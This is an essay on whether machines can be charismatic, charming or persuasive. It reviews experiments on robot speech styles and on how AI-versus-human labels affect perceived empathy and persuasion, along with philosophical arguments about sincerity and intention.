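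That seems too strong. The dead leader has stopped sending signals, but his recordings and reputation remain, and people need something to reinterpret. Few employees would start to find a manager magnetic on hearing of his death if they had never noticed him alive. *Dying for charisma* concludes more cautiously that charisma is "at least in part, a social inference". The finding does show that a leader's charisma can change when nothing about him has changed except that he is dead, so it depends partly on things outside him.

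Haslam and Reicher (2016), in *Rethinking the Psychology of Leadership*, write that leadership is "ultimately proven by followership". This could be true even if followers don't create a leader's charisma, because proving something is different from producing it. For example, a patient's symptoms can prove that the mushrooms they ate were poisonous without being what made the mushrooms poisonous.

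### Pandas

Conservationists regularly call animals charismatic. Giant pandas, tigers and elephants attract donations that beetles do not, although the animals do not intend this. In *Nonhuman Charisma* (2007), the geographer Jamie Lorimer distinguished three kinds of animal charisma. Ecological charisma depends on how easily human senses can pick out a species, which favours large, colourful or day-active animals. Aesthetic charisma comes from an animal's looks and behaviour. Corporeal charisma is the attraction naturalists feel to a kind of animal after years of practical contact with it, sometimes one that the public finds dull.

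Lorimer's account relies on human responses throughout, but much also depends on the animal's own features. The panda has black eye patches and a round face, and a charity would struggle to make a woodlouse equally popular. An animal that flies by day has an advantage with people because of both its habits and human eyesight.

Pandas don't fit the signalling account well, because they don't express moral conviction or set high goals. A defender could say that the fundraisers send the signals and use the panda as a symbol, but then charisma would belong to the fundraisers, which is not what people mean when they call the panda charismatic. Weber's definition also fits badly, because pandas meet only half of it. People think pandas are exceptional and give money for their sake, but don't treat them as leaders or take instructions from them.

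So something can seem exceptional to people without knowing its effect on them, as pandas do. This removes one reason for denying that machines can have this half of charisma. For a machine to have the other half, which pandas lack, people must do things because it asks or advises them to.

### Robots that talk like Steve Jobs

Several experiments have tested this on a small scale by changing how a robot speaks, building on earlier measurements of human speakers. In *What makes a charismatic speaker?*, Niebuhr, Voße and Brem (2016) analysed about 4,000 syllables from Steve Jobs's presentations of the iPhone 4 and the iPad 2. He stood out from a reference sample of speakers in melody, loudness, tempo and fluency. Mark Zuckerberg's presentations were near the opposite extreme on most of these measures.

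In *Speech Melody Matters* (2020), Fischer, Niebuhr and colleagues then generated robot speech with a standard synthesiser and adjusted each recording by hand to match one man's averages or the other's. Despite the title, they changed more than melody. The Jobs-like speech was higher, louder and faster, with a wider pitch range, shorter pauses, fewer hesitations and more emphatic accents. The underlying voice was the same in both versions and sounded like neither man. The researchers tried the two versions in three situations.

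| What the robot did | Participants | Jobs-like speech | Zuckerberg-like speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small humanoid robot in a video asked people to choose the longer of two questionnaires | 209 | 79% did | 72% did |
| Two small robots recommended rival sights for seven stops in Paris | 15 | 59% of choices | 41% of choices |
| A large service robot gave health advice, and participants were later offered fruit or sweets | 31 | 44% took fruit | 33% took fruit |

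All three differences favour the Jobs-like speech, but the evidence that it changed anyone's behaviour is weak. The differences in questionnaires and fruit could be due to chance, and the fruit difference amounts to about two people. (The health robot also offered to measure blood pressure and recommended taking the stairs. Everyone accepted the offer, and everyone who went on to another experiment upstairs took the stairs, so these requests could not show a difference between the voices.) Fischer and colleagues report a significant result for the Paris trip, with a *p*-value of 0.043, but their test statistic, *t* = 2.11 with 14 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.053, just over the usual limit of 0.05. They also found a significant difference when they pooled the questionnaire and fruit results, but only with a one-sided test.

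The effect on people's impressions was more consistent. In all three studies, participants rated the robot with Jobs-like speech as more enthusiastic, charming and passionate. Their ratings of how persuasive and how convincing it was did not differ significantly in any of the studies. Apparently a robot, like a person, can become more charming without seeming more convincing.

Without a neutral voice for comparison, we can't tell whether the Jobs-like speech made the robot charming or the Zuckerberg-like speech made it dull. The researchers also lengthened some syllables in the Zuckerberg version to imitate his hesitations, which made it slow, although the real Zuckerberg talks fast. Two earlier robot studies that varied only pitch or expressiveness found no effect on persuasion. Fischer and colleagues suggest that this is because charismatic speakers differ from others in several features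 at once.

*Charismatic speech features in robot instructions enhance team creativity* (2023), by Fischer, Niebuhr and others, reports a later experiment on a narrower set of features. In 30 small online groups, 100 students invented a new chocolate product, following instructions from a robot in three videos. In one version the robot's voice was higher, had a wider pitch range, stressed a few words each minute and was altered slightly to sound as if the robot was smiling. In the other version the voice was lower and flatter, without stressed words. The researchers scored the groups' ideas, which averaged 26.6 for originality and 9.95 for detail with the livelier voice, and 18.4 and 7.33 with the flatter one.

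These differences are large, but they are less certain than the statistics suggest. Each group produced one set of ideas and its members shared one score, yet the analysis treated the scores as 76 independent results, one for each person who completed the questionnaire. The study contains at most 30 independent results. Large differences between classes added more noise, and one class was already exhausted when it began.

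The students also rated the robot on the adjective "charismatic". Brewer Gillham (2023) wrote in *Can charismatic robots help teams be more creative?* that the students found the livelier robot more charismatic, but the published results show no significant difference on that word. The clear differences were in enthusiasm and passion. Students were also less inclined to agree that the livelier robot would understand how they reasoned. So if the creativity result holds up, the voice had its effect on creativity without giving students the impression that they were understood.

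### Is copied charisma borrowed?

One could object that the charisma in these experiments belonged to Steve Jobs, who developed the way of speaking that researchers transferred to a robot. The robot would then deserve no more credit for the charisma than a printer does for the beauty of a Vermeer print.

One reply is that people copy charisma too, so if copying made it borrowed, hardly any speaker would own theirs. Niebuhr, Brem and colleagues, in *What makes business speakers sound charismatic?*, write that research is making tone of voice a "trainable matter", and the earlier analysis of Jobs included advice for speakers. Hitler rehearsed his public manner, and Schuller and colleagues note that he sounds relaxed and almost likeable in the only known recording of him in private. A manager who learns to use stories and rhetorical questions on a course is copying other people, who copied them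 from someone else.

But a trained manager still decides when to pause, and when she notices that one joke has fallen flat, she drops the next. The robots in the experiments made no such choices, since researchers set every accent in advance with audio software. The robots did little more than play the speech, which is a weak basis for calling them charismatic even if the speech was. The objection therefore works against these robots because they contributed so little, wherever their speaking style came from. It would be much weaker against a system that chose its own words and emphasis in response to the person in front of it.

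Another version of the objection applies to such systems too. Hoverflies have yellow and black stripes like a wasp's, and birds avoid them although they can't sting. The stripes and the power to deter birds belong to the hoverfly, but they work only because birds have met wasps. Similarly, a passionate voice may impress us because we have often heard people sound like that when they cared about something. A machine that uses the voice would then depend on the human speakers who gave it that meaning, and if everyday machines all began to sound passionate, we might stop being impressed. This is a good reason to expect copied charisma to lose its effect, but it does not show that the machine lacks charisma in the meantime. It also applies equally to human speakers who fake their passion.

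### What a charismatic machine would have to be

Schuller and colleagues describe their goal as machines that can *appear* charismatic. They plan to exploit the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better. If a machine behaves in ways that people associate with charisma, people will infer that it has the personality that usually goes with such behaviour.

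Calling this an error assumes that charisma is a quality behind the behaviour. If followers confer charisma, they can't all be wrong about the machine's charisma, though they can be wrong about its kindness or wisdom. The blueprint relies partly on a questionnaire by Konstantin Tskhay and colleagues that mixes the two ideas. It measures charisma with six statements about a person, including "makes people feel comfortable", which describes only an effect on others, and "knows how to lead a group", which seems to require some understanding. Another statement is that the person smiles at people often, so a chatbot without a face would score lower.

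Gladden, in *The Social Robot as ‘Charismatic Leader’* (2014), thinks robots could exercise charismatic authority in Weber's sense. He expects three types: the saint-martyr, whom people follow for its superior morality; the superintelligence, whose knowledge they find intoxicating; and the seducer. A robot would need traits such as moral righteousness or personal charm, or at least seem to people to have them. Gladden's examples come mostly from fiction, including the robot Maria in *Metropolis*, who incites the workers to a ruinous revolt. These examples show that people can imagine such leaders. He grants that when we obey traffic lights and recorded announcements, we are really obeying the people who put them there.

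Gladden also argues that nobody will decide to follow a robot, and that people will instead discover that countless small habits have already made them obedient. *On Charisma*, an article in Cambridge's alumni magazine, CAM, concludes the opposite, that charisma has no power until we decide to "buy it". Gladden may be right about how people come to rely on machines, but what he describes is hard to recognise as charisma. For Weber, charisma's followers feel complete personal devotion, born of enthusiasm or of despair and hope, and it would be odd for them not to notice it. He used "discipline" for prompt and automatic obedience that comes from habit, which would include a driver routinely following her phone's directions.

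Weber also distinguished authority from influence. Someone who gets his way through erotic attractiveness or skill in discussion has influence, but not necessarily authority. By that standard, neither a chatbot that wins every argument nor Gladden's seducer has charismatic authority unless people come to feel that they ought to obey it. The robot experiments measured ratings and small favours, so they are not evidence of authority.

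Weber's account can still admit a machine, because he cared about how followers regard their leader, not what the leader is made of. But his phrase "individual personality" is hard to apply to one. Dawkins's Claudia and Claudius were separate conversations with the same system, which was talking to many other people at the same time. If a thousand users became devoted to a thousand such characters, it is unclear whether they would have one leader or a thousand. Calling the machine charismatic in Weber's sense therefore requires specifying whether followers are devoted to the system or to the individual characters.

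On the signalling account, a machine is charismatic if it sends the right signals, and language models already produce the verbal ones. But a recording of a great speech sends them too. The account could exclude the recording by requiring the speaker to choose the signals or to hold the values they express. A chatbot can choose words to suit an audience, at least in a mechanical sense. Whether it can hold values is much more controversial, and if charisma requires them, we can no longer determine whether a machine is charismatic by counting its metaphors.

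On the attribution account, a machine is charismatic if followers see it as exceptional and follow it for that reason, whatever goes on inside it. Its charisma would therefore be as insecure as the Chinese emperor's. It could vanish after one embarrassing news story, without any change to the system, and it might increase after the company had switched the machine off.

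## Whether charm needs a speaker who feels

Someone who finds her host charming usually thinks that he is pleased to see her. If she learned that he felt nothing for any of his guests, she might say that he had only seemed charming. Many people think about chatbots in this way. They agree that the words are warm, but they believe that nobody is feeling any warmth, so they don't count the charm as real. Their argument from sincerity has three steps:

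1. To be charmed by someone is partly to take them to be warm towards you.
2. A machine feels no warmth, or at least we have no good reason to think it does.
3. So a machine's charm is an illusion in the listener.

Unlike the argument that charm depends on listeners, this gives a reason to treat machines and people differently. But "illusion" could mean two things. A chatbot may have no charm, just as a mirage contains no water. Or its charm may have real effects that rest on a false belief, just as a forged banknote buys groceries as long as shopkeepers think it is genuine.

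The cautious version of step 2 also supports a weaker conclusion than the bold version. If machines certainly feel nothing, users who think a chatbot is fond of them are mistaken. But if we only lack a good reason to think that machines feel, their belief is unsupported but could still be true.

### Con artists, actors and infants

In 1849, New York newspapers reported the arrest of William Thompson, the "Confidence Man". He would strike up a conversation with a well-dressed stranger, ask whether the stranger trusted him enough to lend him a watch until the next day, and leave with the watch. His victims were wrong to think he was friendly, but it would be odd to say he had no charm, since he made his living by it. Like the value of a banknote, his charm was real even though it depended on how people responded.

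An actor in a romantic comedy can charm a full cinema although nobody in the audience believes he is fond of them, and he may not even like his co-star. A defender of the argument could say that the audience imagines his warmth and enjoys imagining it. That is plausible, but it replaces the belief in step 1 with imagination, and people who knowingly imagine something are under no illusion. A chatbot's user could also imagine its warmth without believing in it.

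Newborn babies smile in their sleep, and adults who know that such a smile isn't meant for anyone still find it charming. This shows that a person can charm others without feeling anything for them in particular. It does not show that something without feelings could be charming, since babies do have feelings.

So a speaker who lacks warmth can be charming. A machine's charm may still depend on a false belief, as Thompson's did, and experiments can test this by changing what people believe.

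### The same words under two labels

The basic method is to give two groups the same words, telling one that a person wrote them and the other that a machine did. If the charm depends entirely on believing that a human cares, the second group should not feel it. If that belief makes no difference, both groups should respond alike.

Yin and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation. Each person received a reply from either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another person, and the researchers separately varied which source they named. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, although the human writers were untrained, according to a University of Southern California news release (USC, 2024). People felt less heard if they thought the reply came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than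 expert humans* reports that the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by the machine and the humans when the labels were truthful.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for an answer supposedly written by either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote every answer. People who believed a human had written theirs rated it as more empathic by 0.34 standard deviations, a modest difference. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a human had written the answer would give the higher rating about 60% of the time.

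The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, as the argument from sincerity would predict. A machine can recognize that you are sad without being sad itself, so the label gives you little reason to doubt its understanding. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a Stanford class project by Zhao (2025), repeated the first study with a newer model. Among the 272 people in the analysis, the label made a somewhat larger difference, 0.47 standard deviations. It affected ratings of shared feeling and care but had no significant effect on those of understanding. Even so, people who thought they were reading an AI's reply found it empathetic on average.

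Suspecting that AI was involved can have some of the same effect as an AI label. Rubin and colleagues found that people rated supposedly human replies lower if they suspected that AI had helped, though Zhao's smaller sample showed no significant effect. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people found medical advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic if they thought it came from a human alone. Advice supposedly written by a human with AI help did no better than advice supposedly from AI. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, said in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that perceived sincerity may begin to disappear as people start to assume that every message is AI-generated.

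In two studies with 399 participants, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues found that people treated a message as weaker evidence of its sender's character when it carried a note about AI assistance. The note did not necessarily make them think badly of the sender. A kind letter normally shows that someone took the trouble to be kind, but it shows this less clearly if a machine may have written it.

### Questions about the speaker and questions about the listener

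Some rating scales in these studies concern the speaker, and a lower score on them may only show that people understood the label. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people judge advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble. The researchers measured emotional empathy by asking whether the author seemed to experience emotions or situations similar to the friend's. A language model has never been through a break-up, so a reader who learns that one wrote the advice has good reason to answer "no", even if she likes the advice very much.

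Their first experiment, with 641 participants, found no significant effect of the label, but 288 people had already dropped out of the analysis because they couldn't recall their instructions correctly. In the second experiment, with 500 participants, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08 on a five-point scale, and overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60. Its effects on perceived understanding and perceived wish to help missed the researchers' strict 1% threshold, though both would have passed the usual 5% one. In both experiments, people gave the machine's advice higher marks for quality than the human advice, whichever label it carried. (These people were judging advice meant for somebody else, which may matter less to them than a reply about their own troubles.)

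Asking listeners how they feel is more informative. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 492 students exchanged written answers with a partner for 15 minutes. Some discussed light topics and others increasingly personal ones. They then showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. The partners' answers came either from real students or from fictional students generated by PaLM 2, an older Google model. The researchers had collected all the answers in advance, so neither kind of partner was replying to anyone.

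When people discussed personal questions with a partner presented as human, their closeness averaged 4.48 with the invented students and 3.85 with the real ones. The invented students used more words about themselves, their emotions and their relationships. They had no real lives, so the personal details that brought people closer to them were all made up.

Other participants answered the same personal questions after being told, truthfully or not, that their partner was an AI. Their closeness ended at 3.72, against 4.17 for those who thought the partner was human. Much of that gap existed before the personal questions began. During the conversation, closeness rose by 1.03 steps under the AI label and 1.21 under the human label, so the increase was about 85% as large for people who thought they were talking to an AI. The paper's full title includes the claim that AI outperforms humans "only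 when labelled as human". This is stronger than the results support, because the test of whether the label mattered more for the AI's answers than for the human ones was not significant.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between human and AI replies, all truthfully labelled. Participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep, then picked a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI". Across three studies, they chose the human deck 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first study and 0.2 in the third, and felt more heard by them. The human replies in the third study came from crisis responders and other writers chosen for their quality.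 The comparison of ratings is slightly biased, because people rated AI replies only when they had asked for one.

People in these experiments could be comforted without being fooled about the source, so step 1 is too strong if it means believing that the speaker is human. But the preference for the human deck suggests that people want something besides comfort. Nautilus reported that in another of Perry's experiments, 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply. They may want someone to know what happened to them and care about it, which is reasonable even if a chatbot writes a better condolence letter.

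Part of a chatbot's advantage in such letters may come from a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues sorted empathic language into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing someone's words and validating their feelings. They compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 human ones and found that the models' replies were highly formulaic. If readers respond to the formula, it makes sense that much of their response remains when the text is labelled as AI-written, because the label doesn't change the formula.

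### Do labels weaken persuasion too?

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested labels on political messages. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a case for each of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 percentage points on average. Every participant read a message, so some of that rise might have other causes, but the comparison between labels is sound because the researchers assigned them at random.

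The label made little difference, though most participants believed it. Support rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). The gap grew to 1.82 points when the researchers excluded people who hadn't believed the label, but it was still not quite significant. Older participants, however, reacted less favourably to the AI label, by about 3 points.

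In one experiment described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments significantly less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. But people can be persuaded by something they judge unpersuasive. In another experiment, people who learned that advice came from AI thought its source less competent, but were just as willing to use the advice.

We can compare the two kinds of outcome by expressing each label's effect in standard deviations. The figures for closeness and policy support are approximations based on the published means and errors.

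| Experiment | What people reported | Advantage of the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao | Empathy in a reply to their own experience | 0.47 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy in a reply to their own experience | 0.34 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness after a personal conversation | 0.25 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Emotional empathy in advice to someone else | 0.21 |
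| Gallegos and colleagues | Change in support for a policy | 0.06 |

The effect on policy support is only about 0.18 even at the unfavourable end of its confidence interval, so feeling understood does seem more sensitive to the label than attitude change is. But this compares separate experiments with different texts and participants, and only one of the five measured attitude change. A better test would vary the label on a single conversation and measure both outcomes.

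A plausible reason for the difference is that a fact about drug prices is as good a reason for importing drugs whoever mentions it, whereas "I know how you feel" is worth less from someone who can't know. Gallegos and colleagues, whose messages relied on evidence and experts, similarly expect a larger penalty for messages that sound more personal. If so, the AI label should weaken an appeal that begins with the death of the speaker's brother more than one that begins with a budget forecast.

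### Horse_ebooks

In all these experiments, people responded at least as well to words they believed a human had written. The opposite happened with the Twitter account Horse_ebooks. It started in August 2010 as a spambot, a program that posts advertising automatically. It was supposed to sell ebooks, but it mostly posted random fragments of them. *The Moral Act of Attributing Agency to Nonhumans* describes how people who loved the account wrote poems and fan fiction about it, asked it for advice, and celebrated when it followed them back. One wrote, "I love you so much, and you're not even real."

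In September 2011 two artists, Bakkila and Bender, bought the account. Bakkila then chose the fragments himself, posting at odd hours to mimic the program's schedule. In February 2012 a journalist reported that the account was a spambot, which was no longer true, and its following later grew from about 40,000 to 200,000. One of its best-loved posts, "Everything happens so much", dates from June 2012, so followers who admired it as a machine's accidental wisdom were admiring a line Bakkila had chosen.

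The New Yorker revealed the truth in September 2013. Some followers shrugged or claimed to have known all along, but many were sad or furious. One called the account "dead to me" and used the hashtag "betrayed". Another complained that some posts had already revealed the truth, but wrote, "I still wanted to believe in the mindless spam."

These were jokey posts by people who chose to comment, and the account stopped at the same time, so it is hard to separate anger at the author from disappointment at the ending. People might also resent any two-year deception. Still, the followers had enjoyed the account for years while believing it had no feelings towards them or anyone else. Part of its charm was that it didn't seem to be trying to charm them. If people can be charmed by something they think is mindless, and less charmed when they discover a mind, Step 1 cannot be true of charm in general.

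The case does show that beliefs about a speaker can matter a great deal. The same posts seemed like found poetry when attributed to a program and like a performance when attributed to an artist. *The Moral Act of Attributing Agency to Nonhumans* compares two theories of agency. Carolyn Miller holds that a speaker's agency arises when speaker and audience attribute it to each other, while Thomas Rickert holds that things can affect us before we attribute anything to them. The article accepts Rickert's point but also argues that attributing agency is a moral act. That would explain why followers felt wronged as well as misinformed.

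### Companion chatbots

Companies also sell chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and users become attached to them even though they usually know from the start that they are talking to software. When the company behind the companion Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023, many users grieved as if a partner had died or changed overnight. Such attachment is not necessarily good for people. Zhao mentions earlier research with colleagues in which some Character.ai users reported emotional support and less loneliness, but use of its companions was correlated with lower well-being. This may be because lonely or unhappy people use companions more.

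Attachment under full disclosure isn't decisive evidence against step 1, because a user who knows that her companion is a machine can still believe that it is warm and cares about her. Dawkins, for example, knew that Claude was an AI and still worried about hurting its feelings.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* mentions a sharper experiment, in which researchers led people to believe that an algorithm had a caring motive, a manipulative motive or no motive. Those who expected it to care found it more empathetic and trustworthy, so beliefs about a machine's warmth affect how people respond to it.

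Other users are charmed without holding any such belief. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), participants doubted that chatbots could care or share their feelings, but they still valued a chatbot that remembered details, noticed feelings they hadn't mentioned, or listened before offering solutions. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that people felt more comforted by a chatbot that the researchers had introduced as a human, although most of them suspected that it was a chatbot. This may be like the optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal even after you have measured them. Warm words can give an impression of warmth even to people who know not to trust it, and those people have no false belief.

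Whether a chatbot's charm rests on a false belief varies by user, and for some users it also depends on whether machines can feel. *Tool or Companion?* (2026) reports a debate about how to interpret simulated empathy. On one view, it can't be genuine however authentic it appears, because a chatbot learns patterns of language and has no bodily emotions behind them. Others are less sure that emotion requires a body, and nobody has a test that would settle the matter. A chatbot's declarations of affection are weak evidence either way, because it learned to write from people who were expressing their own feelings.

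If machines feel nothing, a user who believes that her companion loves her is deceived, and a company that encourages the belief is doing something like what Thompson did. If some machines do feel warmth, she may be right, and the sceptical user is missing something. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out that a parent's empathy keeps its value even if the child doubts that it is genuine. But neither answer would change the measurements of closeness and comfort, or make a charming chatbot less charming to people who already assume it feels nothing.

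## Whether persuading requires an intention

"Persuade" may be a verb like "murder", which we use only of someone who acts on purpose. If it is, and if machines have no purposes, then a chatbot persuades nobody, however many people change their minds after talking to it:

1. Persuasion is intentional.
2. Machines have no intentions.
3. So machines do not persuade.

The philosopher Robin McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, considers three responses. We could loosen the definition so that persuasion need not be intentional. We could argue that machines have mental states, including intentions. Or we could stop calling AI a persuader and call it a persuasive technology, an idea he takes from Luciano Floridi. The persuaders are then the technology's purveyors, the people and companies who use it to spread their messages, as others once used radio and television. McKenna chooses this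 third response because purveyors clearly have intentions, so he can keep the standard definition without having to show that software has a mind. He finds the other two unpromising but does not argue against them, and both have more in their favour than he suggests.

### How strict are the definitions?

Writers who hold that persuasion is intentional usually cite Daniel O'Keefe, whose five features of persuasion include intent. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (2025), McKenna adopts O'Keefe's account and adds that a persuader intends to move an attitude in a particular direction and succeeds only if it moves that way.

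Worthington explains in *What is Persuasion?* that O'Keefe's list describes clear cases, which nearly everyone would accept as persuasion, and is not a strict definition. She compares the problem to defining a condiment. Ketchup is one, a burger bun isn't, and people can argue about hummus. A chatbot that changes minds without intending to might be a similarly debatable case of persuasion.

Worthington's examples also suggest that success is more central to persuasion than intention is. She points out that "I persuaded her, but I failed" makes no sense. But "I accidentally persuaded Casey to take Intercultural Communication" does make sense, and it needs "accidentally" only because we would otherwise assume that the speaker meant to do it. If intention were part of the meaning of "persuade", this sentence would sound contradictory, as "I accidentally murdered Casey" does.

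Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, give four conditions for *rational* persuasion, the kind that works by reasons. A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if:

- A causes B to adopt it;
- A does this only by giving B reasons in its favour;
- B adopts it because of at least some of those reasons;
- A intends all of this.

The condition about B's reasons excludes lucky successes. Suppose you call someone and urge her to replace her phone because it is insecure. She doesn't care about security, but she can hardly hear you, so she decides to buy a better phone. She changed her mind as you wanted, but not because of the reasons you gave.

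The condition about A's intention separates an act of persuasion from an act that merely has the effect of persuading. If you talk to a friend about a subject without wanting her to reach any particular view, she may come away with a new opinion, but Mitchell and Douglas would not say that you were engaged in persuasion. But they claim only that the four conditions are jointly sufficient. They find it plausible that all four are necessary, but they don't rely on this. So the conditions alone don't rule out persuasion, even rational persuasion, by a chatbot without intentions.

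Other definitions leave intention out. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a report of debates between people and a language model, defines persuasion as the process of altering someone's belief, position or opinion. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* quotes a definition from the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, which requires that someone come to believe something because of the merit of reasons "another person advances". This definition doesn't mention what that person intends, but it excludes any machine that isn't a person.

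Respect is a better reason than textbook usage to insist on intention. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) uses "persuasion" to mean offering reasons in order to change someone's mind on a moral matter, and treats this as an essential way of recognising the other person as a rational agent. If you try to talk me out of a decision, you are treating me as someone who can weigh reasons. Something without intentions could give me the same reasons, but it would not be showing me that respect.

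### Persuading someone by accident

McKenna's example of influence without persuasion is a person who defers completely to a political commentator. When he learns that the commentator thinks higher taxes will harm the economy, he comes to think so too. McKenna says the commentator has influenced him, but would have persuaded him only if he had formed the opinion after reading something the commentator wrote.

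That seems right, but it doesn't show that intention makes the difference. The commentator has not communicated with this admirer, so the requirement of communication already excludes the case, just as it excludes the sleeping student who makes a passer-by want a nap. To test the role of intention, we need a speaker who communicates reasons and changes someone's mind with them without meaning to.

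Suppose a law student in a practice debate has to argue for abolishing juries. She believes in juries and only wants a good mark. A caretaker stacking chairs at the back finds her reasons convincing and turns against juries. It seems natural to say that she persuaded him without meaning to, even though the case doesn't meet Mitchell and Douglas's last condition.

J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) explains why this is possible. If I tell you that the ice is thin, I may be warning you *in* saying it, and I may frighten you or persuade you to turn back *by* saying it. I can warn you with the words "I warn you that the ice is thin", but I can't persuade you with the words "I persuade you that the ice is thin", because persuasion depends on the effect on you. Austin called such effects perlocutionary and noted that they can fail to occur when the speaker intends them, and can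 occur when the speaker doesn't. On his account, people can persuade by accident, just as they often frighten others by accident.

Some verbs of this type do require an intention, since nobody coaxes or wheedles by accident. "Persuade" seems to lie somewhere between "frighten" and "coax", which may be why scholars disagree about it.

A definition of persuasion can be too loose. According to *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation*, A persuades B of something via trust if and only if A utters it and B believes it because of A's utterance. Suppose a man mumbles in his sleep that he left the oven on, and his wife believes it because he said it. By this definition he has persuaded her, which sounds wrong to most people.

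The student may differ from the sleeper in that she meant to speak, make a case and be understood, even though the caretaker's change of mind was a side effect. So people probably don't have to intend to persuade in order to do it, but persuading may still require *some* intentional act of communication. A machine that intended nothing would be more like the sleeper, although its arguments would be much better than his.

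### Can a machine intend anything?

The claim that machines have no intentions can also be disputed. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. People do this when they play against a chess computer. They can't trace its calculations, so they assume that it wants to win and will see an obvious threat. Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail.

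The strategy works fairly well on a chatbot that has instructions to defend higher water charges. If a tenant says she can't afford them, we can expect it to mention a rebate or the cost of burst pipes, because it is "trying" to win her over. We can predict this without knowing anything about the numbers inside it. But if she asks it to argue the other side, it may do so just as readily. A barrister argues for whoever hires her, but she doesn't change sides because a juror asks. If a chatbot gives up its aim this easily, the intention we attribute to it explains less of what it does.

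John Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality counts against the idea that machines have intentions. In philosophy, *intentionality* means being about something, and intending to do something is only one example. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because people use the word that way, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's thought about milk doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, so its intentionality is original, or "intrinsic", as Searle usually put it. He held that computers have only the derived kind.

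If Searle is right, a chatbot's sentences can mean something even though the chatbot means nothing by them, just as a shopping list can be about milk without having any intentions. Dennett replied that human intentionality is derived too, since natural selection gave our brain states their functions much as an engineer gives machine parts theirs. Searle and Dennett could agree about everything a chatbot does and still disagree about whether having intentions takes more than behaving in ways that can be predicted by attributing intentions, so experiments on chatbots seem unlikely to settle the question.

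Derived meaning is enough for an argument to persuade a reader. A tenant who reads that the old pipes lose a quarter of their water understands the sentence the same way whether it comes from a chatbot or a leaflet. The words persuade the tenant through their public meaning, which doesn't depend on what goes on inside the thing that produced them. Someone might object that only a being with intentions can communicate, and so only such a being can change minds *by what it communicates*. That may be true in one sense of "communicate", but the tenant can be persuaded without communication in that sense.

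Philosophers of language have asked a related question, whether chatbots perform speech acts, mainly by examining assertion. In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and that other agents must be able to sanction it. They think training for accuracy may give a language model's outputs this function, but that the models still can't assert because nobody can sanction them. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne find strong considerations on both sides. They classify chatbots as "proto-asserters", drawing a comparison with how children develop into full asserters.

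Neither conclusion settles whether chatbots persuade, because asserting is something people do *in* speaking, while persuading is something they do *by* speaking. A three-year-old who says the neighbours are moving may not yet be able to assert in the full sense, but she can still convince people that it's true.

### Inherited intentions

The idea that the purveyor is the real persuader predates chatbots. In *Persuasive Computers* (1998), BJ Fogg of Stanford set out a programme for a new field that he and others called captology, from "computers as persuasive technologies". He defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change how people behave, feel or think about something. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas, but it persuades nobody because there is no intention behind it. Fogg added that the storm might qualify as a persuasive tactic if an umbrella manufacturer could cause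 it.

Fogg held that machines have no intentions but can inherit a type of intent from people. He distinguished three ways in which this can happen:

- The intent is *endogenous* if it comes from the designers, as with video games that teach children good health habits.
- It is *exogenous* if it comes from whoever provides the technology, such as a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope of making him tidier.
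- It is *autogenous* if users want to change themselves, as when someone buys a calorie counter to eat less.

His later book *Persuasive Technology* has a section with the title "Persuasion Is Based on Intentions, Not Outcomes".

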